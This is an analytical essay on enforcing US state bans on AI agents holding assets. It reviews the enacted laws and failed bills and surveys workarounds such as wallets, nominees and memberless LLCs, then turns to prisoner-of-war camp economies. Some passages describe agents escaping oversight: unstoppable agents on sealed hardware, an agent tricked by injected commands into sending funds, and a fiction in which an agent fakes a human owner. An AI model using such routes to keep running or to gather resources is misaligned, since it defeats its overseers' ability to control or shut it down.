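# Can bans on AI agents holding assets be enforced against informal workarounds?

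## What would a ban on AI agents holding assets forbid?

Since 2022, four US states have passed laws that bar AI from being a legal person. Legislators in several other states have also tried to bar it from owning or controlling property. The texts are short, and courts have rarely considered them. They matter more than in 2022 because AI systems now spend money. Once software can earn, pay and save, its developer, its user or conceivably the software itself may have a reason to evade a ban on holding assets, and nobody yet knows how well such a ban would work.

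An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as buying, selling or signing up for services, with little human direction. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Fagan (2026) uses the example of planning a birthday party to distinguish agents from chatbots. A chatbot returns a list of things to think about, while an agent picks a theme, draws up the guest list and shops for the presents.

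In 2026, AI agents that make purchases mostly spend someone else's money. A person lets an agent use a card or bank account, perhaps with a spending cap, or a firm gives it access to a company account. The third option is a cryptocurrency wallet, a store of digital money that anyone with the secret key can spend. A wallet may have no bank or name attached to it, unlike a card or company account, for which a bank has a human or corporate customer on file.

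### Title, control and benefit

Suppose a developer puts $500 in a cryptocurrency wallet, gives an agent the key with instructions to trade, and then forgets about it. Two years later the wallet holds $40,000, and the agent has been paying its own server bill out of the profits. This raises the question of who owns the money.

A court would almost certainly find that the money belongs to the developer. Title is ownership that a court will recognise and protect, and people don't normally lose it by forgetting about their money. Control is the practical power to use, move or withhold an asset, whoever has title to it. Here the agent has control every day, and if the developer has lost the only other copy of the key, nobody else has any. Benefit is the hardest of the three to assign. The developer gets nothing from money he has forgotten, the hosting company gets a monthly fee, and the rest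 goes into keeping the agent running. In everyday life one person usually has title, control and benefit, so people rarely distinguish them.

Fagan gives the example of a newsletter run by software that gathers articles, mails them to subscribers, collects the payments and pays its bills. If the record of who owns it disappears, the newsletter keeps coming out. Fagan also discusses a harder case from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which agents start new agents that no human asked for. Cowen thinks nobody owns the new agents. Fagan replies that property law can already assign them an owner, because the owner of a thing can own what it produces, and if no owner can be traced, whoever takes it first can acquire it.

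An owner might also remove the record of ownership on purpose. Tax authorities struggle to tax income from an asset they can't trace to anyone, so an owner might renounce an agent on paper but continue to benefit from its services. Any test of a ban has to include this case.

People used nominees long before software could trade. A nominee is a person or company that holds an asset in its own name for someone else, such as a cousin whose name is on the deeds of a flat. Nominees are often legal. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately controls or profits from the asset. Customer identification is the legal duty of financial firms to establish who their customers are. When the customer is a company, this commonly includes asking who the beneficial owner is.

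These identity checks all assume that a human is ultimately in control of the account. If a person opens an account and then leaves an agent to run it, the bank has verified the person's name and passport but doesn't know who or what decides where the money goes. Financial firms ask for names because the law requires it, and payment systems could work without them. Fagan cites a 2014 article by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who pointed out that banks could let accounts trade with one another on proof of a passcode alone.

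### What a legislature could prohibit

A non-recognition rule is a law under which an AI system cannot have title to assets, but no one is punished if it controls them. The rule would not change the case of the forgotten wallet, because the developer has title with or without it. It would matter if the agent sued in its own name, say to recover stolen coins or enforce a contract, because the agent would lose.

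A control ban forbids anyone to let an AI agent have independent control of assets, so the developer would be in breach from roughly the day he stopped checking on the agent. The ban's scope depends heavily on what "independent" means. Its drafters would have to decide whether control is still independent when there is a monthly spending cap, or when a human approves four hundred purchases with one click. A careless definition of AI would also cover trading programs, which have placed orders for decades without a person approving each one.

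A service ban forbids banks, exchanges, hosting companies and other intermediaries from serving an AI agent that acts for no identified person. The exchange where the forgotten agent trades and the company that rents it a server would both have to find out whom it acts for, and cut it off if it acts for no one. They could do this without finding the developer.

### What the states have enacted

Idaho was the first state to deny AI legal personhood. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) passed the House 50–17 and the Senate 30–5, and took effect on July 1, 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". A second sentence preserves the legal personality of corporations and other entities that already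 had it.

Utah's law, in force since May 2024, is the most carefully drafted of the four. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of any other person, which covers ownership without naming it. It forbids courts, the legislature, local legislative bodies, and agencies that make rules or decide cases from granting legal personhood to an AI or recognising it in one, though a later legislature could repeal the law. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the statute as vague and unconstitutional on its face in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025).

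North Dakota and Tennessee passed narrower laws. An early draft in North Dakota would have denied AI systems and corporations personhood or "any right personhood entails". The version that passed, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023), only excludes artificial intelligence from the definition of "person" in the state code. Tennessee's bill was also narrowed. As its sponsors first described it in the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the bill also excluded AI from the legal meaning of "life". It became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026, and the summary of the enacted law on the bill tracker FastDemocracy mentions only the definition of "person", which excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines.

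*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) treats all four laws as bans on AI personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) doesn't count North Dakota's, because it only tells readers of the code how to interpret a word. Liebman seems right on the text, and the same reasoning would apply to Tennessee's law. In those two states, a judge working outside the code, or a later statute with its own definition, would have more room to recognize AI personhood. How much more won't be clear until there is a case.

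### The bills that name property

The bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin go further in their wording. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would not recognize any AI system as a legal entity "capable of owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI system generates or manages would legally belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation".

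The clause determines only what the law will recognise, so the word "controlling" doesn't make it a ban on control. An agent with the key to a wallet controls the wallet whether or not Ohio recognises it, and the clause imposes no duty on the person who handed over the key. In the legislature's own summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, Strohacker (2025) writes that the bill "prohibits" AI systems from owning property. But a prohibition addressed to software binds no person, and another section of the same bill voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable.

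The attribution rule is more substantial because it gives a tax office or an injured party a human being to pursue, and in the case of the forgotten wallet it identifies the right one. It works less well when a laboratory trains the model, a start-up builds the agent and a customer runs it, because the "or" between development, deployment and operation covers all three without saying who comes first. If the developer is anonymous, the rule gives them no one they can pursue.

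Ohio's bill would also require owners to keep "proper oversight and control measures" over AI systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. This duty is the closest the bill comes to regulating control. An owner who failed in it might be negligent, but that would matter only after something had gone wrong and someone sued. Meeker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, found that the bill would have no direct fiscal effect on the state, which is consistent with its setting up no inspector, register or licence.

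Missouri's versions, *Senate Bill No. 859* in the Senate and *HB 1769* in the House, have almost the same property clause. They would also let courts hold a parent company liable if its shell company is underfunded or if someone used a corporate structure to obscure liability. So the drafters foresaw firms using other companies to avoid damages claims, but they did not have in mind agents hiding assets.

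One related bill came closer to a control ban. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012*, which a committee approved in February 2026, would have stopped companies from giving an AI system final authority over matters that call for fiduciary judgment (judgment on someone else's behalf), including "approval of material transactions". The clause would seem not to cover a private person's own wallet, since nobody is a fiduciary for their own money. The only sanction was that the AI's appointment to a role with such authority would be void, whereas the same bill would have made certain deepfakes a felony and unlabelled AI political advertising a misdemeanour.

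| Text | Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Non-recognition | Nobody by name; in practice courts and public bodies | None |
| Utah | Non-recognition | Courts, legislature, local legislative bodies, agencies that make rules or decide cases | None |
| North Dakota, Tennessee | Non-recognition, through the definition of "person" | Whoever applies the state code | None |
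| Ohio HB 469; Missouri SB 859 and HB 1769 | Non-recognition, plus attribution of assets to a responsible person | Courts and agencies; owners, developers and manufacturers for the safety duties | No fine or offence; a possible negligence claim after harm |
| Missouri SB 1012 (committee version) | Non-recognition, with a fragment of a control ban | As above, plus companies that let an AI approve major transactions | Appointment void; no fine for the company |

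None of the texts in the table is a service ban.

None of the property bills has become law. Ohio's had three committee hearings in autumn 2025, and the following summer the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) page still listed nothing after November 13. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the two-year session ends this month.

In Missouri, SB 859 got a hearing on March 4, 2026, according to Legilist's *SB 859*, but never reached the governor. The legal tracker Ungovr records that HB 1769 and a companion bill, HB 1746, died at adjournment, although a House committee had backed HB 1746 by nine votes to none. SB 1012 got furthest, passing the Senate on May 6 after being amended again, but a House committee heard it and voted it down on May 12.

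Wisconsin's AB 959 would have barred AI from owning or controlling property, according to the local radio station MIX 108. The legislature's *Assembly Bill 959* (2026) page shows one hearing, on February 4, and no vote. The tracker PRIA lists the bill's Senate companion as failed.

The property clauses should not be blamed for this record. *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026) reports that at the hearing on SB 859, the Missouri Chamber of Commerce objected to unclear language, lost investment and a possible clash with President Trump's executive order on state AI laws. In *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, Bos (2026) argued against SB 1012 for the technology trade group NetChoice, objecting to product liability, the chatbot rules and the timetable, but not to the ownership clause. A likely reason is that the clause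 would have cost NetChoice's members nothing, since they would own their agents' earnings with or without it.

### Why ban it at all?

Idaho passed the first of these laws for reasons other than a fear of AI accumulating wealth. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Liebman, who favours wider legal personhood, calls this a moral panic built on apocryphal examples. Later sponsors talked more about AI. In Tennessee, Michele Reneau pointed to chatbots on election ballots, AI chief executives and suicides among people attached to chatbots, while her co-sponsor Mark Pody wanted a line between machines and "God-created life". KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that Mike Moon of Missouri had tried an AI companion and noticed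 that it never told him he was wrong. Ohio's Thaddeus Claggett told Fox News that the aim was to keep humans firmly in control of machines.

Cody Maynard, who has a similar bill in Oklahoma, gives the most practical reason. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, he argues that if an AI could be a person, a company could blame it for an accident and avoid responsibility. Ohio's attribution rule addresses that worry fairly directly. If an agent could legally hold its own assets, a company could leave injured people to sue the agent instead, and they would recover nothing if it had no money.

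There is also a safety reason for a ban, which the sponsors mostly leave unsaid. An agent with money can rent computing power and so keep running after its developer has stopped paying for it. It can also hire people, buy other firms' services and spend money on influence. A commentary in AI Frontiers includes this among the real risks of AI personhood: a highly capable system might use the right to own property, make contracts and control companies to build up wealth and political power to everyone else's detriment. The commentary adds that a sufficiently powerful AI might do so even without legal status.

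The standard reply is that AI systems never had these rights. Liebman knows of no court or jurisdiction that has recognised AI as a person, apart from Saudi Arabia's purported grant of citizenship to a robot called Sophia in 2017. AI Frontiers concludes that the exclusion laws have little immediate effect beyond stopping judges from recognising AI personhood later. That has some value for anyone who thinks such recognition would be dangerous, though scholars such as Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein think agents with property would be easier to hold to account.

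It does little to address the safety worry, because an agent needs only control of assets, not legal title, to rent servers. The same commentary suggests that a narrower ban, such as one on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market, would address the danger better. That would be close to a service ban, and it would not settle what an agent could do with money kept outside the banks.

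## How could an AI agent hold value without legal title?

An AI agent could have the use of money, or something nearly as good, in at least five ways without any court recognising it as the owner. It could hold the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, work through a human nominee, run a company, build up prepaid credits, or collect favours from other agents. None of these breaches a non-recognition rule like Idaho's or Utah's, and an agent that can already spend what it has may never need a court's help. Control bans and service bans are bigger obstacles, though they hinder some of these methods more than others.

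### A cryptocurrency key in self-custody

A blockchain is a ledger of payments copied across many computers. It records balances under addresses rather than names. Each address has a private key, which is a very large secret number, and a public key calculated from it. Nobody has a practical way to calculate the private key from the public one. To make a payment, software uses the private key to sign the payment details. The computers that keep the ledger use the public key to check the signature, confirm that the balance is large enough, and update their copies. They don't check who or what produced the signature.

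Anyone who knows this number, the key, therefore controls the coins. People who keep the key themselves, without a bank or exchange, have their coins in self-custody, and an agent can do the same. The agent's control may be less secure than it sounds, because anyone who has seen the key can copy it. A developer who kept a copy can empty the wallet at any time. Outsiders can also trick the agent into sending money. Marino and Juels (2025) report in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that an attacker fed commands to an agent called AIxbt and got it to send about $100,000 worth of cryptocurrency. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, sent tokens worth $450,000 when the intended tip was $100, and in neither case was there a bank that could reverse the payment.

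To give the agent sole control, its developer needs hardware that creates the key and never reveals it. Trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read, are meant to do this. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) cites an agent called tee_hee_he, whose developers locked themselves out of its wallet and accounts for a set period.

Other designers want to limit the agent's control. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that keys with unlimited power are a poor fit for agents, and recommends spending caps, lists of approved recipients and emergency revocation. The central rule of *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, is that agents should be "economically capable but never economically sovereign". A developer who used a wallet with such limits would have a decent defence under a ban on agents controlling assets, at least if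 the spending cap were low enough to restrict the agent in practice.

A developer who simply handed over the key would have no such defence. Of the five routes, this is the clearest breach of a control ban, but someone would have to find the developer to enforce it. A service ban could bind exchanges, firms that keep keys for their customers, and issuers of stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar). Marino and Juels name these as the places where someone can still exert control, but add that users often get round them. The ban could not bind the ledger itself, because no firm runs it.

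### How the law treats the key-holder

English law traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, which are physical objects, and things in action, which are rights that the holder enforces by suing, such as debts. Cryptocurrency fits neither category well. The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since December 2, 2025, has one operative section, which allows a thing to be property even if it belongs to neither category. The Act doesn't specify who owns a coin or what possession of its private key proves. The Law Commission explains in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* that the courts are to work out the limits of this third category and the rights that go with it.

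Under the Scottish Parliament's *Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026*, in force since July 1, a person controls a digital asset if they can initiate a transfer of it. The law presumes that the person with control owns the asset unless someone shows otherwise.

The presumption doesn't help an agent that holds a key, because it only ever favours "a person". In the forgotten wallet example, the developer may still have a copy of the key to the $40,000. If so, both he and the agent have control, and the presumption favours him. If he has lost the key, no person has control and the presumption helps nobody. He would then have to prove his title in the ordinary way, for example with a record of the original $500.

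Scotland's rule on buyers may matter more in practice. Someone who takes a digital asset in good faith and for value becomes its owner even if the seller didn't own it. A hosting company that accepts coins from an agent would want that protection. But the Act refers to the "person" who transferred control, and an agent isn't a legal person. A court would probably treat the transfer as the developer's act. If nobody knows who the developer is, the hosting company's position is less clear.

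### Does the agent own the coins anyway?

*Open Letter to Ohio House Reps* urges legislators to reject House Bill 469. In the discussion beneath it, the letter's author wrote that an agent with the key to a wallet "owns" the cryptocurrency, whatever courts may say. Another commenter replied that this is no truer than saying a lake owns a suitcase of money that someone left in it. The author answered that a lake can't send the suitcase anywhere, whereas an agent could pay the people it has harmed, so suing the agent might get them compensated.

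That answer seems right about control but wrong about title, since a thief can also send back stolen coins without owning them. A right to sue the agent wouldn't help much either unless the agent then paid, because a court can't take the coins without the key. The letter's case is stronger where the developer is dead or anonymous, because Ohio's bill could then leave injured people with no one to sue. To the rule that whoever first captures an untraceable agent owns it, Fagan would add a bounty for cases where capturing the agent costs more than it is worth. But this can't work if the hardware really keeps everybody out.

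*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, raises a different objection. It lists the belief that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among five common misconceptions. The survey distinguishes intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet adds neither, since it lets software pay without a human approving each payment, which conventional finance can also do, and whoever runs the server can still switch the software off.

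Most agents in 2026 run on a server that someone else can switch off, so holding the key doesn't by itself settle who controls the coins. Switching off the server stops the spending, but it doesn't recover the coins if nobody else has the key. Hu and Fangting (2026) also point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that an agent running on a blockchain freezes when its money runs out, and anyone who tops up the wallet, even decades later, can start it again.

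Sources also disagree about whether someone can always shut an agent down. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) points to companies that sell inference (the computing that runs a model) for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, and describes existing agents as operating "with no human able to reach in and stop them". That description is overstated for an agent that runs on a single host. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* acknowledges that one operator could halt the agent in its own design.

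The claim is stronger with many hosts, and Allen and colleagues themselves list unstoppable agents as a danger of combining the two technologies. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic research from October 2026 to suggest that models may soon copy themselves without access to a data centre. The survey dates from August, and its answer depends on there being a server whose operator someone can find, which may not be true for long.

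### A human nominee

An agent could rely on a person who opens an account and carries out its instructions. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) observes that today's agents depend on a human's legal identity, bank account or keys for everything they do. The arrangement becomes a workaround when the person makes no decisions and has no interest in the money beyond a fee.

When a nominee holds title for an AI agent, the agent has less protection than a human client would. A man who puts a flat in his cousin's name may be able to sue if the cousin sells it, because courts often enforce such arrangements, but an agent that isn't a legal person can't sue. The nominee can empty the account, and no one will object unless a developer claims the money. The prospect of more fees is about the only thing that keeps the nominee honest, and someone earning $50 a month would be strongly tempted to take $40,000.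 The arrangement therefore suits small balances better than large ones.

The developer is a more plausible nominee than a stranger. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to divide the earnings of an agent that makes copies of itself. Each copy might keep everything in its own wallet. All the copies might share a wallet that the developer set up and can drain. Or each might have a private wallet and pass its surplus to one it shares with the developer, an arrangement the paper compares to a tax. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If they are right, the early pressure on a ban would come mostly from people who want the income.

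A nominee formally satisfies a service ban, because the bank has an identified customer. A control ban fits better, because a nominee who leaves every decision to the agent has given it independent control. But the proof would be in private messages, and in the bank's records the nominee would look like any other customer who had automated some payments.

Requiring a verified human owner for every agent might not solve this. Hu and Fangting tested the idea in design fiction set in 2035, in which one side drafts rules for inheriting agents and the other attacks those rules. In the final round, an agent complies with every rule by presenting a fabricated human owner, who "is a costume the agent is wearing". Each stronger identity check in the game also made a false identity more valuable. This is a story the two designers worked out with the help of language models, so it is evidence that the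 loophole is conceivable, but not that any agent would use it.

### A company run by software

A limited liability company (LLC) is an American type of business whose owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how it is run. Bayern's *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) proposes using an LLC to give software most of the practical powers of a legal person.

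A founder sets up an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a program decides. The founder transfers the program and its property to the company, then resigns. The company now holds title to these assets, the program controls the company, and no human member is left to overrule it.

Whether this works depends mainly on whether the company can survive its last member's resignation. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern 2019) starts from the model statute behind the LLC laws of more than twenty states. Under that statute, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members unless its operating agreement says otherwise. New York's statute allows 180 days or another period set by the agreement. Bayern concludes that a company could continue without members indefinitely.

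The lawyer Matthew Scherer is the main critic, first in a series of blog posts and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company with no members stops being an LLC. He also argues that the statutes were written for companies run by members or managers, and that New York's use of "him or her" for a manager shows that the legislature had humans in mind.

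*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) answers each point. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same law expressly allows for a period with no members. The model statute defines a member-managed company as any company that isn't manager-managed, so the phrase "member-managed" imposes no requirement of its own. As for the pronouns, companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

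Bayern has the stronger argument on the text, but it is less certain that judges would accept it. A grace period after the last member leaves reads most naturally as time for a successor to step in, and a judge could easily adopt that reading. The stakes might also influence the judge. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises.

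Bayern's method could work even if this argument fails, however. Two LLCs could each be the other's only member, so neither would ever lack a member. Or a company could have 1,000 scattered members, each paid a small sum, and require 990 of them to agree to any change. If 20 had promised to vote no, no change could pass. A promoter could also lie about who the member is. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would have to discover the arrangement before challenging it. Because other states defer to the law of a company's home state on its internal affairs, only one state would need to allow the arrangement.

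This is the only one of the five routes that defeats the purpose of a non-recognition rule. An LLC is already a legal person, and remains one under Idaho's law. It can own property and sue in its own name, so the program behind it doesn't need legal recognition. But the state that registered the LLC can sue to dissolve it, and Bayern notes that the program would have to be able to hire a lawyer or lose its lawsuits by default.

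A control ban would put the founder in breach on handing over the company, and the founder's name may be in the paperwork. The ban's limits are hard to set, because a legislature would have to answer Bayern's question of what separates a company run by software from one whose single member has promised by contract never to interfere. A service ban works better against the plain version, because a bank that asks an empty company for its beneficial owner will not get a name. The version with 1,000 members can give the bank many names, but they would not be useful.

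Skipping registration is riskier for the people involved. The National Law Review discusses a lawsuit over bZx, a cryptocurrency protocol whose supporters described it as a decentralised autonomous organisation, meaning one governed through code and its users' votes. The plaintiffs argued that American law treats a group like this with no legal form as a general partnership, and that each partner owed the whole debt.

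### Credits, balances and gift codes

Suppose an agent earns $600 in a month and immediately spends it on a year of server time. A rule against agents holding money would no longer apply, because the money is gone, but the agent can keep running for the year. Qu and colleagues' definition of an agent's own resources includes computing credits and paid services as well as funds. A prepaid balance is a reasonable substitute for savings when an agent's biggest expense is computing.

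Legally, a service balance is very different from a cryptocurrency coin. It is ordinarily a promise by the company that issued it, and the account holder, who will be a human or a firm, has title to that promise. The balance would probably fall outside the Scottish Act, which covers only assets that exist independently of the legal system, so control of the login would raise no presumption of ownership. A gift code is somewhat closer to a private key, since whoever enters it first gets the value. But the issuer can usually cancel an unused code, which is not possible with a bitcoin.

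The agent therefore depends heavily on the issuer. This makes credits the easiest of the five routes for a service ban to reach, if the ban covers hosting companies and shops as well as banks. A control ban might not cover credits if it is limited to "funds" or "digital currency", since server time is neither. Drafters could write "anything of value" instead, but they would then have to decide how to treat AI office assistants that can draw on their employers' software subscriptions.

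### Debts and favours between agents

The last route is trading favours, which needs no money. Suppose one firm's agent translates a batch of documents tonight, and another firm's agent will check some code in return next week. Until then, the first agent is owed a favour, which has value but appears in neither firm's books.

If both agents acted within their authority, any enforceable claim would belong to the firms, since an agent that isn't a legal person can't be a creditor. The firms might not know the claim exists. Blycha and colleagues point out that existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or what rights attach to its work.

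So the agent relies on the other agent's records and on that agent continuing to exist. Hawala brokers face a similar problem and have ways of making sure unrecorded debts are repaid. Xu proposes a public score of past performance that agents could pledge in place of collateral, so an agent that defaulted would lose its reputation. But Xu also says that anyone can create a new blockchain identity without permission, so losing a good score would penalize an agent only if the score took a long time to earn.

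Both kinds of ban are hard to apply to a promise of future work. There may be no payment firm involved for a service ban to regulate. A control ban would have to treat the promise as an asset, and a ban that broad might also stop two scheduling assistants from swapping meeting slots.

### What people have built so far

Researchers use "self-sovereign" for agents that can do without an owner, but not always in the same sense. For Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, the point is that the agent has its own wallet keys. Qu and colleagues also require that it pay its way, and set out four levels. At the first, a human sponsor pays for everything. At the second, the agent covers its own costs:

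expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

At the third, it can also start copies of itself faster than others shut them down, and at the fourth it can revise its own code and strategy as conditions change. An agent that only breaks even on average can still go broke in a bad month, so it needs a reserve, which a ban on holding assets would take away.

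The best-known experiment is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong of the blockchain company Phala Network started in 2024. Its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, and issue tokens to pay their costs. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could produce two "children" once the total value of its token reached 500,000, the threshold at the time. Holders of the parent's token voted on what the children would be like. The agents controlled real money, but they got it from human investors. Marino and Juels recount that another agent, Terminal of Truths, was given a wallet containing some of a token, then promoted that token to a value of over $1 million.

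Automaton, an open-source template from the Conway project, takes the idea more literally. According to Bankless' *Web 4 cost of autonomy*, the agent spends less when its wallet runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. It buys its computing from Conway Cloud, the project's own marketplace. The project's description reads "No human operator required", but on the same page its creator, Sigil, reports having bought more servers for Conway Cloud.

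There is little evidence on whether such agents can earn a living. Qu and colleagues cite a benchmark of freelance jobs on which a leading agent succeeded 2.5% of the time, though newer models have done better. They also mention an agent that made about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a blog written by an AI agent, reports that the agent spent $2,370 and earned $50 in 79 days. All five of its sales channels failed within the first 40 days. On one platform every bid was rejected, another brought no work, and a third suspended the account without giving a reason. This is a single anecdote, and the agent depended on a budget of $30 a day that it had not earned.

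## Why did markets appear in prisoner-of-war camps?

AI agents have not been trading long enough to show how well a ban on their holding assets would work, so most of the evidence has to come from people who traded without banks, courts or official money. One often-taught case is the officers' camps where Italy and Germany held British soldiers in the Second World War. Radford (1945), who had left an economics degree at Cambridge to join the army, described the camps' economy in *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* a few months after his release.

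Markets appeared because the men received much the same things but wanted different ones. A camp usually held 1,200 to 2,500 people, in bungalows of about 200. They ate German rations but mainly the contents of Red Cross parcels: tinned milk, jam, butter, biscuits, corned beef, chocolate and sugar. When supplies were regular, the Red Cross also issued each man 25 or 50 cigarettes a week. Parcels from home varied more from man to man. Officers did no paid work for their captors, so there were no wages. The men traded to be more comfortable, since nobody had to trade to survive.

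### From swaps to prices

When Radford's group reached a transit camp in Italy about two weeks after capture, the men were already swapping goods. A non-smoker would give a friend his cigarettes for a chocolate ration. Sikh prisoners at first traded their tinned beef for almost any other food, then learned its value and insisted on jam or margarine. Prices differed from bungalow to bungalow. According to one story, a padre set out with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes, traded around the camp, and came back with everything he had started with and a complete food parcel.

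Within a month the men had moved to a permanent camp and were quoting every price in cigarettes. At first they walked through the bungalows shouting offers such as "cheese for seven", meaning seven cigarettes. Later, each bungalow had a notice board where people listed their name, room number, what they wanted and what they offered. Completed deals were crossed off but still legible, so everyone could see past prices, and prices became more uniform across the camp. Non-smokers became willing to sell for cigarettes because they could spend them later and elsewhere. Transit camps had no such boards, and in one of them the price of a tin of salmon differed by two cigarettes in twenty between the two ends of a hut.

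Middlemen made a living from gaps like that. One man who spoke Urdu bought meat from the Sikhs and sold them butter and jam, until competitors noticed and the gap narrowed. Another, Sam, started with about 50 cigarettes. He bought rations on issue day, held them until the price rose just before the next issue, and checked the notice boards several times a day for price discrepancies. He also paid customers for their sugar before they received it. Sam went out of business when the price of treacle fell while he was holding a lot of it, but he paid everyone in full.

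Credit was part of many deals, perhaps most. A treacle ration might cost four cigarettes now or five next week, a weekly interest rate of 25%. Bread came on Mondays and Thursdays, and the price of a ration rose from seven cigarettes to eight by the evening before each issue. Prisoners also sold services, such as laundry at two cigarettes a garment and good pastel portraits at thirty. A coffee stall had a chartered accountant for a time, but later failed, owing several hundred cigarettes.

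In the permanent camps in Germany, the prisoners also had a non-profit shop. Representatives of the Senior British Officer, the prisoner in charge of the others, ran it with a start-up loan from the Red Cross cigarette store. The shop charged fixed prices and accepted only cigarettes as payment. A shirt cost about 80 cigarettes.

### Why cigarettes?

The prisoners had some official money, in German marks, but used it only for gambling debts because the canteen sold little. They bought nearly everything with cigarettes, which were uniform, kept reasonably well, and could be used singly for small purchases and in packets for large ones.

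Smokers would take cigarettes whether or not anybody else did. Berg (2013), in *Was "Cigarette-Money" in World War II POW Camps a Case...*, compares addiction to taxation. People accept a state's currency partly because they will need it to pay taxes, and everyone in the camp knew smokers would need cigarettes.

Why a non-smoker would accept them is the subject of a well-known economic model. *On money as a medium of exchange* (1989), by Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright, shows how a good can become money through its own properties and through people's beliefs about what others will accept. Someone in the model accepts a good he doesn't want if

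extra cost of keeping it < increase in his chance of getting what he wants × value of what he wants

Suppose Allen has bread and wants jam, Brown has cigarettes and wants bread, and Clark has jam and wants cigarettes. No two of them can swap and both get what they want. But Allen, who doesn't smoke, can trade his bread for Brown's cigarettes, then trade the cigarettes for Clark's jam.

Allen has to decide whether to swap his bread for Brown's cigarettes before he has found Clark. Suppose jam is worth 10 points to him. If he keeps the bread, he has a 10% chance of meeting someone tomorrow who will swap jam for it, and if he holds cigarettes the chance is 40%. The switch is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, so he should accept unless cigarettes are at least 3 points more trouble to keep than bread. They are less trouble, because bread goes stale. If Brown had offered hot soup, Allen would have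 refused even if he knew Clark loved soup, because it would go cold before he found him. And if Allen thought nobody with jam would take cigarettes, he would expect to lose a point by switching, so he would probably keep his bread.

Small groups who trust one another can make a single three-way exchange, or let one person owe another for a while, according to an article on the economics site Econlib (2012). This is much harder among 2,000 people, most of whom are strangers.

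Kehoe, Kiyotaki and Wright (1993), in *More on money as a medium of exchange*, analyse the case where the go-between good is the most expensive of the three to store. They assume three equally large groups, whose members meet at random in pairs. Everyone in Allen's position accepts the good if the extra cost of keeping it for a day is below about 14% of the value of what he wants, discounted for the day's wait. Nobody accepts it above about 17%. Between those levels only some accept it, about half of them at 15%. The gain from accepting shrinks as more of them accept, because more people in Brown's position then hold jam, which Allen can get from them directly.

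Experiments only partly support the theory. *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, a survey, reports that people and simple simulated traders often accepted only goods that were cheap to store, and refused goods that cost more to store but would have been easier to resell. The expectation of resale may therefore be a weaker basis for money than the model implies. Prisoners also had other reasons to accept cigarettes, which were easy to keep and which many of them wanted to smoke.

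Cigarettes were also an unstable currency because the men smoked them. When deliveries stopped, the men smoked the cigarettes they had saved, prices fell and trade moved back towards barter. When several hundred thousand cigarettes arrived within a fortnight, prices soared. Their quality also varied. The Red Cross sometimes issued pipe tobacco instead, counting an ounce as 25 cigarettes, but an ounce made 30 hand-rolled ones. People rolled thin cigarettes to spend, even breaking up machine-made ones for the tobacco, until sellers had to inspect each cigarette before taking it.

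### Is this how money began?

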